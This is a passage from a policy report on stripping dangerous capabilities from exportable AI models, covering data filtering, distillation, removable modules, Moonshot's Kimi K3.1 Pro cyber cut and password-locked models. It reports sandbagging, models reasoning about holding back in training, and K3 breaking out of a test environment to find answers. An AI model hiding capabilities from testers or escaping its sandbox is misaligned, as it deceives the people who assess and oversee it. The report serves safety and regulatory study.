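A buyer who has the weights can also train the model on the same folder of documents. The filter therefore protects best against people who lack the documents or don't know which ones they need. Many would-be criminals fit that description, but few state weapons programmes do. As O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can find the dangerous passage could also read it without the model's help, which is some comfort.

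On a hosted service, the seller can make use of this weakness. It could offer every customer the filtered model and connect it to a library of dual-use papers only for vetted customers.

### Would it work on a much larger model?

Each Deep Ignorance model took about 3 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the 10^26 threshold in the now-withdrawn US export rule. None of the later experiments described here used a larger language model, and Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than seven billion weights.

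So far, filtering has worked better in larger models. In both the medical and the protein experiments, unfiltered models improved faster with size on the filtered-out subject than filtered models did, so the gap between them widened.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that filtering misses, or from a few examples that a search tool finds. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is a small-scale precedent. It was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A model that reasons at length may also work out missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn. Nobody has a reliable theory of which training text produces which ability.

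The effect of filtering also depends on the subject. Filtering seems to work when a capability depends on precise facts from a small part of the training text. O'Brien's team found little benefit in models that other researchers had trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the effect of removing a whole scientific field appears to last better than that of removing a niche topic. This is a problem for a seller who wants the model to keep the virology knowledge a foreign hospital needs. Results from biology are also weak evidence about exploit-writing, so Moonshot's attempt to remove exploit-writing from Kimi K3.1 Pro needs its own assessment.

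Many leading developers filter their training text, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. According to the 2026 review, model cards, the documents published with a model, still often leave out how much the developer filtered. OpenAI's cut to the biology data for gpt-oss made no visible difference, and without such details outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too narrow or filtering fails at that scale. Makers of specialised biology models have been more open. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

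Rathi and Radford also suggest an arrangement that would suit exports. The developer would train the filtered version first, then continue training a copy on the withheld material to produce the full model for trusted customers. This avoids paying for two complete training runs. However, a buyer with the weights and similar documents could continue training the filtered version in the same way.

### What a checker could inspect

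With refusals or unlearning, a checker has to attack the finished model and infer from failed attacks that the capability is absent. Filtering the training data leaves records that a checker can inspect. This evidence doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to elicit the capability, and sandbagging can't distort it.

Deep Ignorance shows what such records might contain. O'Brien and colleagues describe how they built the keyword list and the classifier, their error rates on labelled documents, the share removed from each batch and the training settings. They also published their code, the training text, the models and many intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). From a seller's version of these, a checker could:

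- search the training text for known hazardous papers, including translations and summaries
- run the filter on fresh documents that specialists have labelled
- train a small model on the same text and test what it knows
- repeat a stretch of training between two checkpoints and see whether the weights come out nearly the same.

The last of these matters because a seller could show the records of one model and ship another.

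Attribution tools could help find what a filter missed. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each piece of training text contributed to an ability. In one trial, the developers fine-tuned a filtered Deep Ignorance model on hazardous papers and used the software to identify the most influential tenth of the tokens. Retraining without those tokens raised the model's error on biosecurity questions 21 times as much as removing a random tenth. A checker could use such a ranking to test whether a seller's keyword list covers the most influential passages.

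An inspection would have to cover every stage of training. The Deep Ignorance models did not go through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a commercial variant, that training might include answers written by the full model, which could reintroduce the missing knowledge. O'Brien's team trained their classifier only on English, so a seller who also trained on Chinese or Russian papers would need filters for those languages.

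The removed documents are the hardest record to share. A checker needs to sample them to judge the filter, but they are also close to a ready-made dataset for a relearning attack. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs. A foreign regulator would probably have to examine such documents on the seller's premises, and the seller's own government might not allow even that.

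## Making a stripped copy of a full model by distillation or removable parameters

A seller who filters the training data ends up with one model, which lacks the dangerous knowledge. To offer the full model as well, the seller has to pay for more training, either a second run or a continuation of the first on the withheld material. Researchers have tried two ways of getting both versions more cheaply. In distillation, the seller suppresses the capability in the full model, then trains a new student model on its outputs. In the other method, the seller steers training so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a known part of the network, then deletes that part from the export version.

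### A near-perfect imitation that relearned quickly

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first asked whether a model that behaves like a never-taught one is equally safe. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a never-taught model of the same design on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the never-taught model on both English and Korean text.

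A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token, so the team could measure the mismatch with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens x of P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the never-taught model gives to token x, and Q(x) is the probability that the imitator gives it. The divergence is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability, and training brought it close to zero. By then the bilingual model predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never been trained on it.

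The team then ran a relearning attack of 500 training steps on Korean text, at several learning rates, and judged each model by the attack that worked best. The imitator recovered its Korean much faster than the never-taught model learned it. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction.

The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly because its weights still held the language, which it had only learned not to use. The imitation training was not the cause, since a third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same never-taught model, learned Korean at about the same speed as that model.

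This is a serious problem for anyone who tests a variant only by prompting it. A checker with hosted access to both the imitator and the never-taught model would get almost identical answers on ordinary text, even though the removal claim is true only of the never-taught model. More questions of the same kind would not help. An unusual jailbreak might still expose a difference, since the team matched the models only on the texts they trained with, but a checker can't count on finding one. The checker would do better to fine-tune the weights or find out how the seller produced them.

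### Suppress first, then distil

A seller with a never-taught model to imitate would simply sell that model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a substitute that any developer can make, in a procedure they call unlearn-and-distill:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the full model. This is the teacher.
2. Create a student with the same design and random weights.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's outputs on the original training text.

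The dangerous documents can stay in that text because the student learns to match the teacher's predictions, rather than to predict the actual next word as in normal training. On Korean pages, an unlearned teacher's predictions are almost useless.

The team tried this with RMU, gradient difference and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, sometimes nearly as well as a model never taught the material.

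The result depends on how well the unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt got 80% of additions and subtractions right and 1.3% of multiplications and divisions. The teacher unlearned with RMU got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was noticeably less resistant.

### How much of the old model to destroy

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training any model of that size, so Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method, UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

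damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × N

N is a set of random numbers like those developers use to start a new model, β sets the size of this noise, and α sets the mix of noise and old weights. If α is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model, with the dangerous knowledge still in its weights. If α is 1, none of the old weights remain, and if β is also 1, the student starts from scratch. When α is between 0 and 1, the student keeps part of the old model and needs less distillation to recover than it would from scratch. The team stopped distillation once the student had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or after one pass through the training text.

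Higher values of α gave more resistance but took more compute. The value needed depended on the capability. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. A regulator therefore couldn't approve a value of α for biology just because it had worked for another capability.

The team reports that UNDO, at its strongest, matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing. But they measured computing in training steps, which leaves out running the teacher on every token. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much computing as running the model once. A teacher of the same size therefore adds about a third, bringing the total to between 80% and 107% of the computing needed for retraining. For a full-sized export variant, UNDO could save almost no computing.

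UNDO needs fewer labels than filtering. Its unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to about 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to classify every document and, as in Deep Ignorance, will miss some. The method also makes more sense for a seller who was going to distil the model anyway for a smaller version that is cheaper to run, because unlearning the teacher first adds little to the cost of distillation.

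The most realistic test used WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity across seven kinds of attack. But it lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by about 5%, and some other methods had a similar tradeoff between resistance and usefulness. The team thinks the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model.

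The WMDP experiment set α to 0.25 and β to 0, so the damage consisted of multiplying every weight by 0.75, which is far from training a new model from scratch. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a Gemma model that had never been taught the material. The evidence that distillation can remove a capability therefore comes from tests on Korean and arithmetic in very small models. The WMDP result supports only the weaker conclusion that UNDO makes an attack harder.

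### Collecting the knowledge in one place

Distillation has to rebuild the model because the dangerous knowledge is mixed in with everything else. If a developer could keep that knowledge separate from the start, deleting it would be easy.

After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these changes depending on the text's topic. They add spare neurons to the network, let dangerous text change mainly those, and delete them at the end. A short round of training on harmless text then repairs the damage caused by the deletion.

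Routing's main advantage over filtering appeared when the labels were incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more than filtering did. Filtering leaves every unlabelled forest story in the training data as ordinary text. With routing, the spare neurons had already specialised in forests, so the model also relied heavily on them for the unlabelled stories, and they took up much of the learning. The researchers call this absorption.

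With complete labels, filtering produced the model most resistant to retraining. Routing did no better than RMU after the team adjusted for routing's general harm to the model, which grew as they routed more text.

They also tried it on a model with 700 million weights, routing 20 words and word fragments connected with virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the region raised the model's prediction error even more on ordinary web text than on virology papers. After 32 steps of repair and a relearning attack with two virology documents, the error was still 0.182 above its original level on virology but only 0.032 above it on ordinary text. That difference is real, but it was measured after a very small attack.

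Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it harder. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves one attention head (a part that relates words to one another) and 64 neurons in each block of the network. It treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled dangerous passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled safe passes through with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
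- Unlabelled text trains everything as usual.

The team removed Spanish from bilingual models to measure how much of it had leaked into the rest of the network. In a model with 64 million weights, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish text, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as a normal model that had read 965,000 tokens of it. The leak was therefore below 1%, and it shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

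They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. To restore the model's original performance on biology articles, an attacker had to train it on 92 million tokens of biology text, the same amount as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. For a model treated with RMU, the attacker needed only 13 million tokens.

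This comes close to testing the removal claim directly. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so the attacker had to supply roughly two-thirds as much biology as the model was originally trained on. But part of the resistance may come from general damage. When Shilov and colleagues compared their model with a filtered one that was equally weak on other subjects, the two recovered similarly in the later stages. The method also slowed general learning by 5 or 6%. The models were too small for WMDP scores to be meaningful, so the team measured only how well the models predicted text.

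### One training run, sixteen versions

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up that trains models from scratch, with models of up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each dangerous subject. In the main experiment, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 possible versions of the model.

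Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering, and the gap between having a module and lacking it widened in larger models. With labels on only half the data, a GRAM model without its modules predicted the forbidden subjects about as well as a normal model 60% of the way through training. For a filtered model, the figure was 85%. (Neither figure would be near zero even with perfect removal, because much of predicting a virology paper is just predicting English.)

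This approach costs a fifth as much as filtering when a seller makes five versions of a model. A seller who wants only a full model and an export variant would save at most half.

The shared weights also learn from the dangerous text, which complicates a claim that the capability has been removed. Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes those weights as temporarily frozen while the model trains on such text. But in the 800-million-weight experiment, they changed on about half of the dangerous batches, because some sharing improves the full model. The relearning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues say that it represents a limited adversary.

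One of the methods compared with GRAM may suit exports better. It trains a model only on the harmless text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each dangerous subject. This matched GRAM in most tests, though it did worse with missing labels and with several add-ons at once. A seller with one dangerous subject to withhold could deliver the frozen model and keep the add-on. A checker could then inspect the training data as with any filtered model, because the delivered weights were never trained on text that the filter caught.

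Nobody knows yet how well GRAM would still work after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

### Cutting knowledge out of a finished model

All these methods require the developer to plan the separation before training begins. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to add the separation afterwards, on much larger models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to every layer and trains the model to send hazardous text to the new experts and ordinary text to the old ones. The seller then removes the new experts and applies RMU lightly to what remains.

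On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, the cut and the RMU step together lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The cut alone lowered it only to 62.9%, so most of the knowledge had never moved into the removable parameters. The general-knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

Jin and colleagues report that the removal survives later fine-tuning, with the biology score rising only to 42.8%. But they got that figure by fine-tuning the model with the hazardous experts still attached and cutting them out afterwards. Only the seller can do it in that order. A buyer who holds the weights has to fine-tune the model after the cut, and the paper includes that case among its control experiments:

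| WMDP biology score (%) | Original | After cut and RMU | Seller fine-tunes, then cuts | Buyer fine-tunes the cut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 |

The team fine-tuned on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed. The buyer's version still regained about 60% of its lost biology score on Qwen3.5, 65% on Intern-S2 and 49% on Gemma 4, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. That rules out the removal claim for biology, although REX did better than RMU alone, after which Qwen3.5's score rose back to 78.8%. Removal held up better for cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5's score rose from 28.2% to 35.9% after the buyer's fine-tuning, compared with 57.6% for the original model. The team did not test an attack with hazardous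 papers.

The seller's order would still be useful when the seller hosts the model and offers customers fine-tuning. The seller could tune the complete model on the customer's examples, remove the experts, and serve only the stripped copy.

Removable parts also create a security risk that a distilled student does not, because the deleted part is a small file that fits the export variant exactly. A foreign buyer who stole that file would have the full capability without stealing the full model. When Jin and colleagues put the experts back into the stripped Qwen3.5, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. Each module in the 800-million-weight GRAM model has 49 million weights, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

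### What a student can still learn from its teacher

A student with random starting weights learns only from the teacher's outputs and its training text, but those outputs can teach it more than the seller intends. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplications and divisions, so it had some of that skill left to pass on. Full probabilities also contain more information than written answers, because they show how likely the teacher rated the answers it didn't give. If a teacher refuses to name a pathogen but still ranks the correct name second, the student could learn the name.

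The student also learns every related skill the seller wants to keep, such as programming. The experiments with Korean and arithmetic provide little evidence of how much further training a buyer would need to turn those skills into exploit-writing. With UNDO at low values of α, the student inherits part of the teacher's weights and perhaps some suppressed knowledge.

### Was Kimi K3 an accidental example?

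Some commentators think a large model has already lost a capability through distillation by accident. Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general tests but is much worse than the leading American models at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have included plenty of programming but few exploits.

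The theory rests on an accusation that nobody has proved in public. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

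The closest Moonshot has come to a denial seems to be a post by an employee, Randy Xian, which Shen (2026) quotes in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Xian joked that if Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Outside experts complained that the officials had given no evidence.

Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first three days on sale, from 9 to 12 June. A developer can also add a teacher model's answers late in training, or collect answers from older Claude models. Still, the short window makes it unlikely that most of K3's knowledge came from Fable 5.

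Two American companies have since made their own accusations. In its September threat report, Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. If true, these accusations make the first half of the theory more plausible, but they don't show that blocked answers caused the weakness.

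Other causes would produce the same pattern. Moonshot may have spent less on exploit training, or had fewer good practice tasks. The British and American government testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with abilities that ordinary customers can't reach. K3 would also have trailed if Moonshot had never copied anything, though The Decoder takes the comparison as support for its theory because nobody could have copied those abilities through the public service.

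A developer could test the idea by distilling two students from the same teacher, blocking the hacking answers for only one of them, then measuring how well each writes exploits before and after a relearning attack. The measurement after the attack matters more for exports, because a student that has seen few exploits may need only a few more to catch up.

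## Kimi K3.1 Pro: a developer's own cut to hacking ability

Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3's successor worse at writing exploits, whatever the cause of K3's own weakness. The company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. It said it had removed cyberattack material from the training because anyone would be able to download the model. Moonshot also reported that a second build, trained without this filtering, wrote working exploits for 90.5% of the flaws in the company's test, compared with 81.0% for the released build.

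K3.1 Pro is a very large commercial model, and its developer has quantified the effect of a cut to its training. When OpenAI cut gpt-oss's biology data, it could compare the result only with a different model. K3.1 Pro isn't strictly an export variant, though, since everyone can download the same files anywhere.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's first long run on general text. Most of the added training was reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas.

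As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. (Mid-training comes between the first training run and reinforcement learning, and uses a more selective mix of text, often with a lot of code.) Moonshot removed the security-related text and tasks and kept the ordinary programming and debugging tasks.

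Neither stage includes the general text on which Moonshot first trained K3, so K3.1 Pro inherits whatever K3 learned about hacking from that text. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered biology out before training began. K3.1 Pro is not a never-taught model, and Moonshot doesn't claim it is. Maier also points out that the launch post gives no information about the training data in general, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the cut was.

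### How much did the cut achieve?

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. Antipov (2026) reports in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that the test recreates real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The model gets the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that makes the program run code of the model's choosing, then use the exploit to read a hidden piece of text. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and the test sets no strict limit on time or on how much the model writes.

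The reports of the test don't give the number of tasks, but the scores suggest it was 21. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) lists four scores, including one for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek. If each score is the share of tasks solved, all four fit a test of 21 tasks. They also fit any multiple of 21, but no other size below 200.

| Model | Score (%) | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
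|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |

If this inference is right, the cut lowered the score by only two tasks, which could easily be luck. Both builds attempted the same tasks, so only tasks that one solved and the other didn't are evidence of a difference. If there were just two such tasks and the builds were equally good, the unfiltered build would win both about one time in four, as often as a coin lands heads twice. If each build had solved some tasks that the other missed, the evidence would be weaker still. For the chance to fall to 1 in 32, the filtered build would have had to lose five tasks and gain none, a drop of 24 points. With 42 tasks, the cut would amount to four tasks, and luck would still produce that result at least one time in 16.

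The test is large enough to show that K3.1 Pro hacks better than K3, because a gap of ten tasks is very unlikely to be chance. But it can't measure a small cut in hacking ability. Even a much larger test would leave some doubt, because Moonshot compared only one build of each kind, and two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models.

Allowing three attempts may also make the cut look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the unfiltered build would succeed on 54% of single attempts and the released build on 42%. But under the same assumptions, the released build would need only four or five attempts to match the unfiltered build's success rate with three. Real retries help less than these assumptions imply, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss, but an attacker working offline can usually make more of them.

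Also, the unfiltered build solved all but perhaps two of the tasks, so a harder test might have shown a much wider gap between the builds, or no gap.

### How outsiders tested K3

Outsiders have published hacking tests of only one of the two Kimi models, K3. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it jointly in July, before its weights were public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws on which Anthropic tested Fable 5. The strongest US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did not get its own code to run in any of the 41 cases, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. K3 still scored above zero because ExploitBench also counts earlier steps, such as reproducing a crash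 or gaining read and write access to the program's memory.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That shows it can take over a small, poorly defended network without human help once someone gives it a way in. But the simulation had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

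These results are a lower bound on K3's ability. The institutes called them preliminary and said that the way Moonshot hosted the model had let them run only some of their tests. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They capped each network attack at 100 million tokens, and they report no attempt to strengthen K3 by fine-tuning, which they probably could not have done without the weights. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were released.

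Moonshot reported that K3 got its own code to run on a third of the company's tasks, but K3 did so on none of ExploitBench's, which shows how much the choice of test matters. The flaws in Chrome may be harder to exploit. Moonshot's hints and loose limits may have helped, or the company may know better how to get good results from its own model. A regulator who had seen only the government's result might have concluded that K3 couldn't take control of a program.

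The security company Irregular later ran its own copy of K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on them. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which requires new research on real targets.

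Testers of either model also have to isolate the machine it runs on. In August, according to Constantin, K3 broke out of a test environment and looked up the answers online. Moonshot's test would be especially easy to spoil this way because it uses publicly disclosed flaws, and exploits for them may already be online.

### Why hacking improves along with ordinary programming

Moonshot attributes the small effect to hacking's reliance on general skills. As a model gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of actions, it also gets better at writing exploits, even if nobody trains it to. The scores fit this explanation, since the unfiltered build solved about 12 more tasks than K3, and the released build, trained without the security material, still solved ten more.

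Someone writing an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles input that its programmers didn't expect, run it, study the crash, change the input and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. Most of this is debugging, done for a different purpose. A developer who wants to sell a good programming assistant has to teach the model all of it.

Facts are easier than skills to leave out of training data because they appear in particular documents. *Deep Ignorance* removed facts about biology by filtering out such documents. The skill of exploiting software is not confined to a comparable set. Even a routine security fix shows where the flaw was, and a model that learns to repair such flaws also learns a lot about how they work.

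Irregular's results support the same conclusion. The company found that K3 was good at adapting published exploit techniques and diagnosing its own failures. It thought K3 lagged the best closed models mainly because K3 was less reliable over long tasks, and less because it lacked basic security knowledge. The extra training for K3.1 Pro targeted long tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, up from 55.95% for K3.

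Moonshot's test also favours skill over knowledge, because it gives the model the source code and a hint, so the model doesn't need to remember much. The *Deep Ignorance* models likewise did well on dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering might have made more difference if the test had provided only the compiled program.

Even so, the comparison doesn't show how much of the hacking skill carried over from general programming. K3 already had some hacking skill, and further training of any kind might have made that skill more usable. The filter may also have missed a lot of security material, which is hard to separate from ordinary code. Telling these explanations apart would require training a model that had never seen security text on general programming, then testing it on exploits. This would be feasible with a small model, but a small model might be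 unable to write exploits even with that training.

The result also doesn't show that a deeper cut is impossible, because Moonshot didn't try to make the model useless for security work. It deliberately left K3.1 Pro able to analyse flaws, arguing that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody has reviewed for years.

A seller's promise that it never trained a model to hack is therefore weak evidence that the model can't. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to hack by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments. But Moonshot's unfiltered build reached 90.5% on its test even though Moonshot had no plan to train it for hacking.

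K3.1 Pro also weakens The Decoder's theory that K3 was bad at exploits because Claude's blocked answers had left a gap in its training. If a shortage of exploit examples had been the main obstacle, a build with even less security material in its later training should not have improved so much. A lack of general practice seems a likelier cause. If K3 did lose the capability through distillation, the loss lasted only three months.

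### Is it enough to stay behind the frontier?

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It says K3.1 Pro meets this aim because the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot makes none of the three claims that a seller of an export variant might make: that the model refuses to write exploits, that it withstands some stated attack, or that the skill is gone.

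Comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models understates how much its release helps attackers. Classifiers and monitoring limit the public's access to Claude Fable 5's hacking ability, whereas anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the ability behind its 81.0% score. Before the release, what an attacker could do depended much more on the models they could already run without supervision than on closed models.

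DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is a better comparison for that reason. If the test had 21 tasks, Moonshot's figures put the unfiltered build of K3.1 Pro one task ahead of this open-weight rival and the released build one task behind it. Avoiding the release of a stronger hacker than an open-weight rival would be a sensible reason for the cut, but a difference of one task is far too small to establish which model is better at hacking.

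Some developers also think that staying behind the frontier is not enough. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains how the AI company assessed its Inkling models, treats a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier as important but insufficient for release. One reason is that a second model of similar strength can still add to the danger, for example if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. Moonshot's standard also has the same moving baseline as Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks.

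### What a regulator would still need

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, with or without fine-tuning. Antipov noted at the launch that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the weakened skill. Someone would have to attack the weights to find out, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

Restoring the hacking ability would probably take little data, because the gap between the builds is small, the model already has the underlying skills, and practice hacking challenges are easy to find. The model's size is a bigger obstacle. Moonshot's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each fill 2.8 terabytes before any training starts. Most hobbyists couldn't fine-tune a model that large themselves, but a large company or an intelligence service could.

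The unfiltered build picked up its skill from security material that happened to be in a general training mix. A buyer who trained the released model specifically to write exploits, as Z.ai did with its own model, might well raise its score above 90.5%. The attack budget in a test of K3.1 Pro should therefore include such training, and the tester should report how far the score rises as well as whether it returns to the old level.

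The most useful experiment would train both builds on the same hacking tasks and test them at intervals. If the released build caught up within a few training steps, the cut would offer little protection against anyone who can fine-tune the model. Moonshot would have evidence of a more durable cut if the released build stayed behind for a long time. Outsiders can run this training on the released build, but they would need Moonshot's help to run it on the other one.

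Without giving anyone new weights, Moonshot could also publish the number of tasks and the outcome of every attempt, say how much material it removed and how it found it, and report the unfiltered build's scores on ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. The released model is clearly good at programming, but that score alone doesn't show whether the cut made it worse at programming.

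Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Without the second build, outsiders would have known only that the company had removed some data and that the new model was much better at hacking than the old one. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison, and a regulator could make it a condition of approving a variant.

Chinese regulators may soon find such figures useful. In mid-October the government proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restricting exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. If the final rules cover general-purpose models, officials will have to decide whether a programming assistant that can exploit most of the flaws in its maker's own test counts as a restricted tool.

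## Models that hide a capability from the tester

Moonshot published figures that made its own cut look small, which a company trying to mislead regulators would be unlikely to do. The other developers discussed so far also seem to have tested their models in good faith. But a seller who needs an export licence has a motive to cheat, because removing a capability costs money and often weakens the product. A variant designed to score badly only at the inspection keeps all the full model's capabilities, and the seller can tell a favoured customer how to unlock them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) compares this deception to Volkswagen's concealment of how much its cars polluted.

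A model can sandbag even if its seller is honest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can cause sandbagging by accident with an unlearning method that only hides a skill. A model might also hold back on its own. *Exploration Hacking* reports that leading models sometimes reason about holding back during training if they know enough about their situation, though they are less inclined to do it.

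### How few examples restore a locked skill

To test whether testers can bring out a hidden skill, researchers need models they know have one. Greenblatt's team trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, each model did about as well as a much weaker one. The team then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

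For tasks that need long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training repeatedly on a single good worked example often restored most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a page of working, and can memorise it more easily. Training on examples from one subject usually restored performance in the others, even when each subject had its own password. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still very little.

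Training on poor examples worked less well. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed that model but often stayed far below their true level, however many examples the team used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 in a similar way, using answers from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

A tester who has no examples of correct answers, and can only mark the model's answers right or wrong, has to use reinforcement learning. The model must produce some right answers before training can reward them. Training this way worked for code, but the models that performed very poorly in mathematics while locked seldom found a right answer, so it brought out much less of the hidden capability.

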